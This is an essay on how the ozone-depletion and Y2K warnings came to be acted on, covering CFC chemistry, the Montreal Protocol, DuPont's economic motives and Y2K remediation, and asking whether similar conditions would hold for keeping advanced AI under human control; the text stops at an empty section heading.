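# Ozone depletion and the Y2K bug: two warnings that were acted on in time, and whether the reasons hold for AI

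## The two problems and what was done about them

In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common industrial chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer. This layer shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. Three years earlier, the computer scientist Robert Bemer had published a warning about programs that recorded the year with two digits instead of four. Such programs cannot tell 2000 from 1900, a fault that people later called the Y2K bug ("Y2K" is short for "year 2000").

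It took years for people to take either warning seriously, but both led to large and costly action before the worst of the predicted harm arrived. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, a treaty that first cut and, after amendments, ended nearly all production of CFCs. Companies and public bodies spent much of the late 1990s searching their computer systems for two-digit years. Both became accepted warnings, meaning that the people able to act on them publicly treated them as true. Acceptance doesn't guarantee action, so the two cases raise the questions of why action followed and whether the same reasons would hold for a current warning, that people may lose control of advanced AI.

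### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. About 90 percent of it is in the stratosphere, between roughly 10 and 50 kilometres up. Ozone makes up only about three in every ten million molecules of the atmosphere, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), yet it absorbs all of the Sun's UV-C radiation and most of its UV-B. When the layer thins, more UV-B reaches the ground. According to NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, more ultraviolet raises the number of skin cancers and cataracts, suppresses the immune system, and harms farming and ecosystems on land and at sea.

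CFCs at first seemed harmless. General Motors' laboratories developed them in the 1920s to replace refrigerants that were flammable or noxious. Because CFCs are neither flammable nor poisonous, manufacturers also used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow foam, and clean electronic parts. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock and his colleagues reported that nearly all of the two main CFCs ever produced was still in the air. They wrote that the presence of the compounds "constitutes no conceivable hazard", as *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* recounts.

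Molina and Rowland worked out where the gases would end up. In the lower atmosphere CFCs hardly react with anything, so they survive long enough for winds to carry them slowly upward, a journey that takes about five years according to NASA's page *O3 Losing an Oxygen Atom*. Above most of the ozone layer they meet ultraviolet light strong enough to break them apart, which sets chlorine atoms free. Two reactions follow:

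Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the upper line a chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen and a molecule of chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the lower line the chlorine monoxide runs into a free oxygen atom, of which there is a supply because ultraviolet light keeps splitting O₂ and O₃. The two oxygen atoms pair off and the chlorine is on its own again. Add the two lines together, strike out whatever appears on both sides, and this remains:

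O₃ + O → 2 O₂

Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone as a catalyst, which means it comes out of the reaction unchanged and can destroy more. NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?* estimates that one chlorine atom typically destroys thousands of ozone molecules before it reacts with another gas that interrupts the cycle, and many thousands during its whole stay in the stratosphere. An older page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, *The Process of Ozone Depletion*, gives a figure of over 100,000. By either estimate, a small amount of CFC does a lot of damage. The damage also continues after production stops, because CFCs already in the atmosphere last for decades.

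Chlorine destroys ozone differently over the poles. The cycle above needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the polar stratosphere at the end of winter. But the polar air contains clouds of ice-cold particles, and reactions on their surfaces build up large amounts of chlorine monoxide. When sunlight returns in early spring, pairs of chlorine monoxide molecules combine, and the light breaks up the product, freeing the chlorine to destroy more ozone. (Bromine, from related chemicals, takes part in a similar cycle.) These reactions turn every two ozone molecules into three of ordinary oxygen, and NOAA puts the loss at up to 2 or 3 percent of the ozone per day. This causes the ozone hole, the severe thinning over Antarctica each southern spring, which nobody had predicted.

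### From the 1974 paper to the end of production

Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, who worked on the phase-out themselves, give the fullest dated account of it in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Molina and Rowland published in *Nature* in 1974, then held a press conference. They said that even a 10 percent loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and called for a ban on CFCs in aerosols such as hairsprays and deodorants. The industry fought back hard. US agencies still banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, after most American companies had dropped them. A few other countries did the same, but most of Europe kept using them. In March 1985, 34 countries agreed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information but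 set no limits on CFCs. That May, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had dropped sharply every spring since at least 1981. On 16 September 1987, 24 nations and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which covered CFCs and halons (chemicals for fighting fires). *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes it as requiring a 50 percent cut in production by 2000. In London in 1990, the parties added more substances and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Further amendments and faster timetables followed. Permitted production of CFCs and halons ended worldwide in January 2010, with a few very small exemptions. By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances controlled by the treaty were no longer being produced.

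The Vienna Convention came two months before the report of the ozone hole, and the American spray-can ban seven years before it. Retrospective accounts can get this order wrong. IISD, for example, lists the American ban among the national measures that countries took after the discovery of the hole. The order matters because the hole cannot explain what governments did before they knew of it. The damage began before all of these dates. According to the thought experiment in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, instruments as good as today's satellites would have detected the first human-caused loss, from carbon tetrachloride, in the late 1950s. That solvent was in use decades before CFCs became common.

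The ozone layer has not yet recovered. Levels of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere peaked in the late 1990s and are falling slowly. By 2022 they were 18 percent below the peak over the middle latitudes. The hole still opens every year, and its size varies with the weather. WMO (2026), the United Nations' weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributes to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. NOAA estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger in the same weather if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

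Full recovery will take decades. If current policies stay in place, ozone is expected to return to 1980 levels around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 international assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. These dates may change. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research showing that space debris and rising emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials in factories could delay recovery by up to a decade. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

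### The two-digit year

Suppose a program stores only the last two digits of each year and calculates the age of someone born in 1965. In 1999 it computes 99 minus 65 and gets 34, which is right. In 2000 it computes 00 minus 65 and gets −65 instead of 35.

The result depends on the program. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, distinguishes systems that would keep running regardless, systems that would accept the nonsense number as valid and corrupt their records, and systems that would stop working. It was almost impossible to know beforehand what a given system would do, so owners had to check.

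Subtraction was only one way to go wrong. Programs also sort records by date and compare dates to see which is earlier, and both operations fail when one date falls in the 1900s and the other in the 2000s. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, repeats a story from the late 1980s about the British retailer Marks and Spencer, whose stock system was said to have rejected a delivery of tinned meat because it read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900 and took the tins to be almost 90 years out of date. In 1992 a 104-year-old woman in Minnesota received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds, since her records gave her year of birth as "88". (Thomas led the international Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche for several years, so he knew the work from the inside and also had a professional stake in it.)

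Programmers had a good reason to leave out the century. In the 1960s, data was often stored on punched cards with 80 columns, and computer memory was very expensive. Three dates took up 18 columns with two-digit years and 24 with four-digit years. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs before he became chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had been proud of the space he saved, and that "it never entered our minds" that the programs would last more than a few years. Loeb describes two American standards that then formally allowed two-digit years. The 1968 standard specified six-digit dates and kept four-digit years for information spanning more than one century, while the 1971 standard let users shorten a four-digit year only in certain circumstances. Two-digit years remained in use after memory became cheap because new programs had to exchange data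 with old ones, and most programmers still did not expect their work to be running in 2000.

Several related faults made the job bigger. The battery-powered clock in many personal computers counted only two digits of the year and stored the century separately, normally as 19, so some machines would jump back to a date in 1980. The year 2000 was also a leap year, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. Programs that treated every fourth year as a leap year handled 2000 correctly, but those that excluded all years divisible by 100 did not. Some programs used 99 or 00 as a code for "last record" or "ignore this". The problem also extended beyond office computers, since lifts, factory controllers and security doors had chips that kept dates. A British government report cited by Thomas put the number of such embedded systems at around seven billion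 worldwide in 1996, and found that about 5 percent failed when tested.

### From Bemer's warning to 1 January 2000

In a 1971 article on the new date standards, Bemer advised "extreme caution" with two-digit years; in 1979 he wrote more bluntly that programs might fail in 2000. Few people acted for years, but the New York Stock Exchange completed a seven-year, $30 million repair project by the end of 1996. The subject became prominent in the United States in early 1995. That May, a survey of 535 organisations in Britain found that 70 percent of IT managers but only 15 percent of senior managers were fully aware of the problem, and that 8 percent of the organisations had carried out a full audit. The US House of Representatives held its first hearing in 1996. By 1997 most audit firms had written to warn clients that they might not approve the accounts without proof that critical systems would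 keep working. In 1998 the problem was on the agenda of the G8 summit in Birmingham, and the British government set aside £70 million to help small and medium-sized businesses. The builder Bovis wrote to the owners of 870 buildings that year to warn that the heating or alarms might fail. That July President Clinton told the National Academy of Sciences that Y2K could become "the first challenge of the twenty-first century successfully met". In February 1999 an international coordination centre opened under the United Nations, with money from the World Bank. On 1 January 2000 "nothing happened, or so it seemed", as Thomas puts it. Many people concluded that the problem had been a myth or a consultants' scam.

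The work done in those years is called remediation, which means finding date-dependent systems, repairing them and testing them before the date arrives. Repairs involved either storing all four digits of the year or using a cheaper workaround. The alternative was to fix on failure, which means leaving a system alone and repairing it only if it breaks. People still dispute how much of the quiet on 1 January was due to remediation, because they disagree about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had nobody acted.

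### Four conditions, and what control of AI means

An enabling condition is a feature of a problem that makes it easier to act on the warning. Four may help explain the two cases. Cheap substitutes exist when something else can do the harmful product's job at a price its users will accept. The substitute may be another chemical or process, and for AI it would be a safer system or way of working. Responsibility is concentrated when a few companies or governments could remove most of the danger by their own decisions. A visible deadline is a date by which people must finish the work or, if there is no such date, a clear sign to non-specialists that time is short. A problem has few losers when most people would lose little from action, and those who would lose a lot are few or easy to compensate. Any of these conditions can hold in part, and ozone and Y2K need not have had the same ones.

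Human control of AI means keeping advanced AI systems, and the decisions people hand to them, answerable to people. It is a political aim that laws, treaties and company policies might all serve. It differs from AI control, a research field that looks for technical ways to use AI models safely even if the models cannot be trusted. Human control concerns gradual dependence on AI as well as sudden catastrophe. Loeb, who wrote about Y2K with AI in mind, worries less about doomsday than about how AI is entering banking, telecommunications and the oil and gas industries in the name of efficiency, so much that even people who have sworn off AI may come to depend on it.

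## The view that science and diplomacy produced the ozone treaty

Several of the people closest to the ozone negotiations said the treaty came about because scientists found a danger and told governments about it, and diplomats turned that knowledge into law. If this account is complete, the four enabling conditions mattered little, and a well-founded warning about another danger might succeed without them.

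Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, titled his January 1988 *Washington Post* article "The Ozone Treaty: Acting Before the Disaster". He was impressed that governments had accepted real costs to prevent a harm that was still largely a prediction. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), greeted the treaty as "the beginning of a new era of environmental statesmanship". Maxwell and Briscoe quote this as an example of how participants oversimplified the causes. Benedick and Tolba were describing their own achievement, but UNEP had certainly worked for the treaty. IISD traces the diplomacy back to a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, which UNEP adopted in 1977, and to a 1981 decision to draft a framework convention. According to Matthew Paterson, a scholar interviewed for GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*,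 UNEP also fought to keep the UN General Assembly out of the talks, on the principle that 20 people agree more easily than 200.

The political scientist Peter Haas made the view more precise in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). He drew on files from UNEP and the US State Department, and on more than 35 interviews from 1988 to 1990 in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters. He concluded that an "epistemic community", a network of experts who agree on the science and share values and policy goals, had led governments to act. Speaking to GESDA, he contrasted these experts with government-appointed ones, who he said tend to give the advice that policymakers want.

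In the ozone case, the network consisted of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers in several countries. They collected evidence, took it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both form their policies. Sometimes they persuaded individuals, and sometimes they took over the channels through which governments made decisions. They had the most success with the United States and with DuPont, the largest CFC producer. Once those two changed their policies, the situation was different for every other government and company.

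Some of the people involved fit this description well. According to IISD, Molina recalled that he and Rowland took the issue to policymakers and the news media because they saw no other way to get society to act. Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist whom DuPont hired in the early 1980s, was later the only industry member of an international panel that reviewed the ozone measurements. One difficulty with the theory is that it defines the community partly by shared policy goals. An expert who accepted the chemistry but opposed a ban would not count as a member of the community, so it is no surprise that its members agreed on what to do. Haas also records tension between the members and their opponents, whom one scientist at a non-governmental organisation called "Martians" in a 1988 interview.

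A better test is whether governments moved when the experts' knowledge changed.

### What scientists knew before the treaty

Molina and Rowland inferred the conclusion of their 1974 paper from Lovelock's measurements and known chemistry. They had not observed any loss of ozone. The paper attracted little publicity until September of that year, when they presented it at a conference of the American Chemical Society.

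Ozone varies so much with the season and the weather that a loss of one or two percent would have been hard to detect, so the argument depended on computer models. Haas counts at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 processes driven by light in the stratosphere, and most models included about 150 or fewer of these. Scientists used the models to project ozone levels a hundred years ahead, and the results depended heavily on how fast they assumed CFC emissions would grow. The projected harm to public health was 90 percent greater with growth of 2.5 percent a year than with growth of 1.2 percent. Emissions double in 28 years at the higher rate and in 58 at the lower, which helps explain the difference.

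The US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, estimated how much ozone would be lost once the atmosphere had fully adjusted to continued emissions. In 1976 its best estimate was about 7 percent. It then raised the estimate to 16 percent, and lowered it to between 2 and 4 percent in reports of 1982 and 1983, as Maxwell and Briscoe recount. Much of the change came from new laboratory measurements of how fast particular reactions run.

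After the 16 percent estimate, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend its rules on CFCs from spray cans to other uses, and eventually to ban the chemicals altogether. Little came of the proposal, because lower estimates then made the case for further regulation look weak. Governments did respond to what experts told them, in this case by doing less.

The warning had been accepted, but it led to only one visible measure, the removal of CFCs from American spray cans, before action stalled for about five years. The estimates were only part of the reason. Press and public attention had already faded after the removal, perhaps because people thought the problem was solved. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, also had little sympathy for the wider regulation that some EPA staff wanted.

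The lower estimates also did not reflect the losses over Antarctica, where ozone was already dropping sharply each spring while the Academy was revising its figure down to 2 to 4 percent. The models left out reactions on the surfaces of polar cloud particles, so better measurements of the other reactions could not have revealed the problem.

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey found the ozone loss over Antarctica with a ground-based instrument called a Dobson spectrophotometer. It measures how much ozone sunlight has passed through by comparing the light's strength at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly. Scientists express the result in Dobson units. According to NOAA, 100 units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at the temperature and pressure of the Earth's surface. At the British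 station at Halley Bay, the October average fell from around 300 units in the 1960s to around 200 by 1984. The three scientists suspected chlorine and said so in their 1985 paper, but their measurements showed only that ozone had declined, not why.

### Signed before anyone was sure of the cause

For the next two years scientists argued about why the ozone over Antarctica had thinned. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs. Others thought that winds were lifting air with little ozone into the stratosphere there, or that a peak in solar activity had created extra nitrogen compounds, which also destroy ozone.

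Measurements of the air inside the hole could distinguish between these theories. Chlorine produces chlorine monoxide when it reacts with ozone, so the air should contain a lot of it if chlorine was responsible, but there was no reason to expect this if winds had merely moved the ozone elsewhere. In August and September 1987, a US-led expedition flew research aircraft from southern Chile into the hole and measured high levels of chlorine monoxide. On the flight of 16 September, the day governments signed the Montreal Protocol, ozone dropped steeply just where chlorine monoxide rose.

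The scientific case became much firmer almost as soon as the treaty was signed. In October the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told the US Senate that there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial gases containing chlorine were largely responsible for the change over Antarctica. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, on which McFarland sat, reported on its re-examination of existing records from ground stations and satellites. It found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already decreased by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. In one respect this was worse news than the hole, because the losses were at latitudes where many people live. Earlier models had not predicted such losses until well in the future. Maxwell and Briscoe add that nobody could yet explain the losses or say how far they would go.

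Governments and companies then moved quickly. DuPont announced within a week that it would stop making CFCs, and that September Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, called for a total ban. The twelve countries of the European Community agreed to one in March 1989. In June 1990 the treaty's members met in London and set a timetable for ending CFC production by 2000.

The 1987 treaty was much too weak to solve the problem. EPA officials had said in 1986 that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. The treaty required a 50 percent cut, so by the EPA's estimate chlorine would have kept accumulating, though more slowly. The decision to end production came after the aircraft flights and the Trends Panel. Haas's explanation therefore accounts well for the tightening of the treaty in 1990, which closely followed new knowledge, but less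 well for the original signing in 1987, which came before it.

GESDA lists science that was "solid, little contested" among the reasons for the treaty's success. This fairly describes the science in 1988, but in 1987 it applied only to the basic chemistry.

Negotiators in 1987 had evidence that did not depend on knowing what had caused the ozone hole. NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies had published a large international assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, the year before. New production figures showed that growing use of CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foams had more than made up for the decline in American spray cans, and manufacturers expected further growth of several percent a year. With emissions rising at that rate, models similar to those in the assessment showed significant ozone losses under almost every set of assumptions, a result that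 DuPont's own scientists reached in 1986. UNEP also brought scientists together in 1987 to compare what different models predicted under various plans for controlling CFCs.

Benedick used this evidence to argue that the treaty was a precaution. He said the hole had not driven the negotiations, because nobody could say with confidence what had caused it. If he was right, governments acted on an uncertain but good enough forecast, which is a more encouraging precedent than a treaty prompted by a visible disaster.

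### What the hole did

Maxwell and Briscoe disagree with him, writing that the hole "was a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". The word "hole" helped because it frightened people in a way that a declining trend could not. In the spring of 1986 environmental groups called for immediate cuts. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council warned of an emergency that would make Chernobyl "look like a trash fire at the county dump". Thomas, then the new head of the EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere.

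The dates give this some support. Countries that favoured controls on CFCs, known as the Toronto Group after a meeting that Canada had hosted, had put forward a proposal by 1984. They could not get it into the Vienna Convention, two months before the report of the hole. Some 28 months after that report there was a treaty with binding cuts. (GESDA gives a different order, in which scientists observed the hole two months after the signing of the Montreal Protocol. That seems to confuse the Protocol with the Vienna Convention, and it would rule out any influence of the hole on the 1987 treaty.)

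Showing that the hole made the difference is harder, because so much else changed in the same 28 months. The international assessment appeared, production kept growing, and American companies came to expect strict regulation at home. The treaty's terms also suggest that the hole had no large direct effect on the negotiators. If they had believed that CFCs were already destroying a large share of the ozone over a continent, halving production by 2000 would have been an oddly mild response. Once they did believe it, they decided to end production altogether.

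The hole more probably contributed to the treaty by increasing public pressure and changing how people treated uncertainty. In the early 1980s, doubts about the models had been a reason to wait. In 1986 scientists were, if anything, more uncertain, because none of them had predicted such a large loss. Yet Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the hole alarmed scientists partly because they couldn't explain it. A model that misses a danger completely is unreliable, as is one that overestimates it, but only the first failure makes people want to act sooner. Few warnings are likely to get such help, and the scientists who issued the original warning could not have planned for it.

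Maxwell and Briscoe do not think fear was sufficient either. They conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives all had to favor the same outcome. Their account is compatible with Benedick's in that the negotiators would have had little to negotiate about without the research that began in 1974. If nobody had studied chlorine in the stratosphere before the ozone hole was discovered, its cause would have been unknown and it would have been a scientific curiosity for some years.

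### Models of a world without the treaty

The Montreal Protocol was signed thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper. Whether that was in time depends on which harm is meant. The treaty came too late to prevent the ozone hole, which had opened several years earlier. To estimate what it did prevent, scientists model a "world avoided" in which CFC use keeps growing.

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues published one of the best-known simulations of a world that never regulated ozone-depleting substances. They assumed that production grew by 3 percent a year, which would multiply it by twelve between 1980 and 2065. The simulated world had lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. Severe losses over the poles lasted all year. In the 2050s ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics also collapsed, because the air there became cold enough for the kind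 of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060 skin-burning ultraviolet radiation had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

A 2021 study led by the atmospheric scientist Paul Young added the effect on plants, which take less carbon dioxide out of the air when ultraviolet light stunts their growth. The study compared a world in which CFC use keeps growing with one in which governments control CFCs and the ozone layer recovers. *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol*, by Parker and Young, summarises the results. Without controls, average ultraviolet levels later this century are 4.5 times as high as today's. Plants absorb half as much carbon by the 2050s and less than 15 percent as much by 2100, which leaves 30 percent less carbon in plants and soils and 30 percent more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

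That extra carbon dioxide causes 0.8°C of warming. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and their direct effect adds another 1.7°C, for a total of 2.5°C. The 0.8°C figure is the less certain of the two. The range in the 2021 study was 0.5 to 1.0°C, depending on how badly ultraviolet light damages plants.

IISD cites estimates that the ozone treaties prevent two million cases of skin cancer a year. In the United States alone, it puts the total avoided by 2100 at 443 million cases of skin cancer, 2.3 million skin cancer deaths and 63 million cases of cataract. Totals like these also depend on behaviour, because many people would have covered up or stayed indoors if ultraviolet levels had multiplied. That would have reduced the number of cancers, but it would have been a serious loss in itself.

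All these models calculate what would happen to the atmosphere if people released a given amount of CFCs, but they can't show that people would have released that much. By 2020 the simulated world has lost a sixth of its ozone, and it is hard to believe that governments would have seen this and still done nothing until 2065. The simulations with no controls on CFCs also leave out the fact that customers and companies in the United States had turned against CFC sprays before any treaty existed. A later or weaker agreement is a more realistic alternative to the Montreal Protocol, and the benefit of acting in 1987 is the difference between that outcome and what happened. This benefit would still be large, because CFCs last for decades and each year of delay adds more to the air, but it must be smaller than the figures above.

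The models also don't isolate the effect of the 1987 text, because they compare a world without controls to one with everything that followed, including the amendments that turned a 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out. And they provide no evidence about why governments signed, since the simulated catastrophe would be the same whether companies wanted the treaty for commercial reasons or scientists persuaded governments to accept it.

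### The recovery so far

The measured recovery is slower and less dramatic than the disaster in the models. According to the WMO, levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared.

The trend in ozone itself is harder to detect, because weather can hide it for years at a time. WMO reports that the shortfall of ozone inside the hole peaked at 36.7 million tons in 2025, more than 25 percent below the 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million. A year later the hole reached 10.5 million square miles on its largest day, about 90 percent of the record from September 2000. Judging the treaty by one year or the other would lead to opposite conclusions. Newman, quoted by NOAA, thinks a better sign of healing is that the hole tends to form later in the season than it used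 to. But the timing also varies, and depletion began relatively early in 2025.

In a 2025 study, Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and their colleagues used a method from climate research called fingerprinting to separate the treaty's effect from the weather. They simulated how Antarctic ozone should change, month by month and at each altitude, if ozone-depleting substances were falling. They then looked for the same pattern in satellite measurements and checked whether natural variation or rising greenhouse gases could have produced it. They attributed the recovery mainly to the fall in ozone-depleting substances, with 95 percent confidence. This is strong evidence that the phase-out is working, and because it comes from observations of the atmosphere, it doesn't depend on guessing what governments would have done without a treaty.

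The 2022 assessment projected that the ozone layer over the Antarctic would recover by about 2066, 79 years after the treaty was signed and 92 years after the first warning. NOAA said in November 2026 that the layer was still on track to recover later this century, though the delay that Down To Earth describes could push full recovery towards the 2070s. The 2026 assessment also examines the newer question of how ozone would respond if governments tried to cool the planet by injecting particles into the stratosphere.

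## The view that economic interest produced the ozone treaty

DuPont resisted regulation for twelve years and then, in September 1986, came out in favour of worldwide limits, before anyone knew what had caused the ozone hole. People who explain the Montreal Protocol by economic interest think the company changed sides because it now expected to make more money from replacing CFCs than from selling them. They make a similar argument about the US government, whose economists calculated that the country would gain far more from cutting CFCs than it would spend. If they are right, the warning succeeded because the most influential company and the most influential country both stood to gain. The treaty would then be a poor precedent for problems where powerful companies and countries expect to lose.

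### A promise and a lost market

In the mid-1970s DuPont, which sold CFCs under the name Freon, owned more than half of the capacity for making them in the United States and nearly a quarter of the world's. On 30 June 1975 it announced in a *New York Times* advertisement that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Greenpeace quotes the advertisement in *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company's conduct. The promise committed DuPont to little at the time, because it left open what evidence would count and who would judge it.

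Meanwhile DuPont joined other chemical companies in putting $3 to $5 million into academic research, and tried to persuade Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the results. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quotes a senior DuPont executive who told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". A company spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

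Consumers acted before the research was finished, and American demand for aerosol sprays soon fell by more than half. Sunstein attributes this to people being able to picture skin cancer easily and losing almost nothing by giving up a spray can. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced at a news conference that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other large companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and New York State required labels on them. After the federal ban of 1978, American production of CFCs for aerosols fell by nearly 95 percent.

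The boycott and the ban did lasting damage to the business. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the global market. These companies had more factories than they needed, and for over a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. Their European competitors kept selling CFCs for spray cans.

DuPont had also been looking for substitutes. It spent about $70 million on this research in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). By 1980 the company had found several compounds that could replace CFCs in some of their uses, but it stopped funding the research once the pressure for further regulation had faded. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". A refrigerator maker had no reason to pay more for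 a chemical that did the same job while CFCs were legal and plentiful, so the substitutes would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs.

### Why DuPont changed sides

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began the review of ozone models that showed large losses if CFC production kept growing. The company concluded internally that production should stay at its existing level, and senior management agreed. Steed also had political reasons for supporting a limit. He and Kevin Fay, who ran a trade group that DuPont had helped found in 1980 to fight regulation, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry moved first. DuPont had already experienced American restrictions on CFCs that Europe did not match, whereas a treaty would restrict its competitors too.

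In a statement on 26 September 1986, DuPont concluded that it would be "prudent to limit world-wide emissions of CFCs" while research continued. It still saw no immediate danger at current emission levels, but production was rising again, and nobody knew how fast it could safely grow. The company asked for a protocol under the Vienna Convention and argued that only joint action by countries would work, partly because of "trade and economic equity questions".

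Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the producers understood even a limit on growth as the beginning of the end for CFCs, since customers in a growing market would not stay with a product whose supply could not grow. CFCs were a bulk chemical with thin margins, sold to large customers at a discount. The substitutes would require difficult engineering and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies could compete and prices would be high. According to Greenpeace, the director of DuPont's Freon division noted that regulation was about to eliminate 70 percent of a $3 billion world market and saw in this "a tremendous market potential".

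In one popular version of the story, DuPont gave up CFCs because its patents had run out. Tolba said something close to this in 1990, telling *New Scientist* that the industry had supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and the new compounds would be more profitable. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision. Economic interest could still explain it, because poor margins on CFCs would have given the company the same motive.

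DuPont, however, wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA was pushing for ten. It accepted the treaty's 50 percent cut partly because the likely alternative was a faster phase-out under American law. On 4 March 1988, almost six months after governments had signed the Protocol, Heckert wrote to US senators that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and DuPont announced later that month that it would stop making CFCs entirely.

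### Did science drive the decision?

DuPont said that it had followed the science. One of its managers, Dwight Bedsole, testified to Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effect during the week it was made. Heckert said that the company had not hesitated once hard evidence appeared.

The timing supports them, since Heckert's letter and the phase-out announcement were less than three weeks apart and the Trends Panel's report came out in between. But Falkner points out that the panel did not recommend a particular policy. DuPont could have defended the 50 percent cut as a reasonable compromise, as most industries that used CFCs continued to do. Its managers also knew that the findings would bring faster regulation. The vice-president for external affairs argued that if DuPont did not withdraw from CFCs first, a competitor would, and would get the credit.

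Bedsole may well have been telling the truth. The managers had little need to discuss money that week if they had already decided in 1986 that the company's future lay in substitutes. CFCs also brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so the company could afford to keep its promise. The new evidence probably determined when DuPont acted, and the economics made it willing to act. In the early 1980s, when substitutes had no market, DuPont had already made its promise but treated scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait.

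### Substitutes were neither cheap nor ready

Most substitutes for CFCs were still years from large-scale production in 1986, although people often say that the ozone problem was easy because cheap alternatives were already available. European producers feared that year that DuPont had made a secret technical breakthrough, but in September DuPont said that substitutes would take roughly five years to introduce in volume, and only if there were incentives to do so. Companies still had to test the compounds for toxicity, build factories and redesign the equipment that would use them. One alternative, CFC-22, was already in large-scale production, but most refrigerators and air conditioners needed different parts to run on it.

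The substitutes were also expensive. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the industry expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. Later estimates were lower. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) assumed two to three times the price, depending on the type of compound.

Substitutes for CFCs were affordable because CFCs were such a small part of the price of most products. Suppose a refrigerator sells for $600 and contains two pounds of CFCs in its cooling circuit and insulating foam. Freon cost $1 a pound wholesale in the 1980s, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cost of Coolness Makes Hot Topic*, and the National Academies used almost the same price, $2,250 a tonne. At $1 a pound, the CFCs in this refrigerator cost $2, or a third of one percent of the selling price. A substitute at five times the price would cost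 $10 and make the refrigerator $8 (1.3 percent) more expensive. At ten times the price, it would cost $20 and add $18 (3 percent).

A buyer might not notice the difference, but a company supplying the chemicals for a million of these refrigerators would see its sales rise from $2 million to between $10 million and $20 million. Higher production costs would absorb much of the increase, and DuPont expected to sell smaller quantities of substitutes than of CFCs. Even so, the higher price was enough to make a marginal business attractive.

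The example leaves out the cost of new compressors and production lines. Maxwell and Briscoe judge that manufacturers could manage this cost if they made the change when they were bringing out new models anyway. The manufacturers worried more about a rapid phase-out that would make existing machines useless. So the condition of cheap substitutes held for new refrigerators in the sense that mattered to buyers, even though the chemicals themselves were costly. It held much less well for machines already in use.

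### Who gained and who lost

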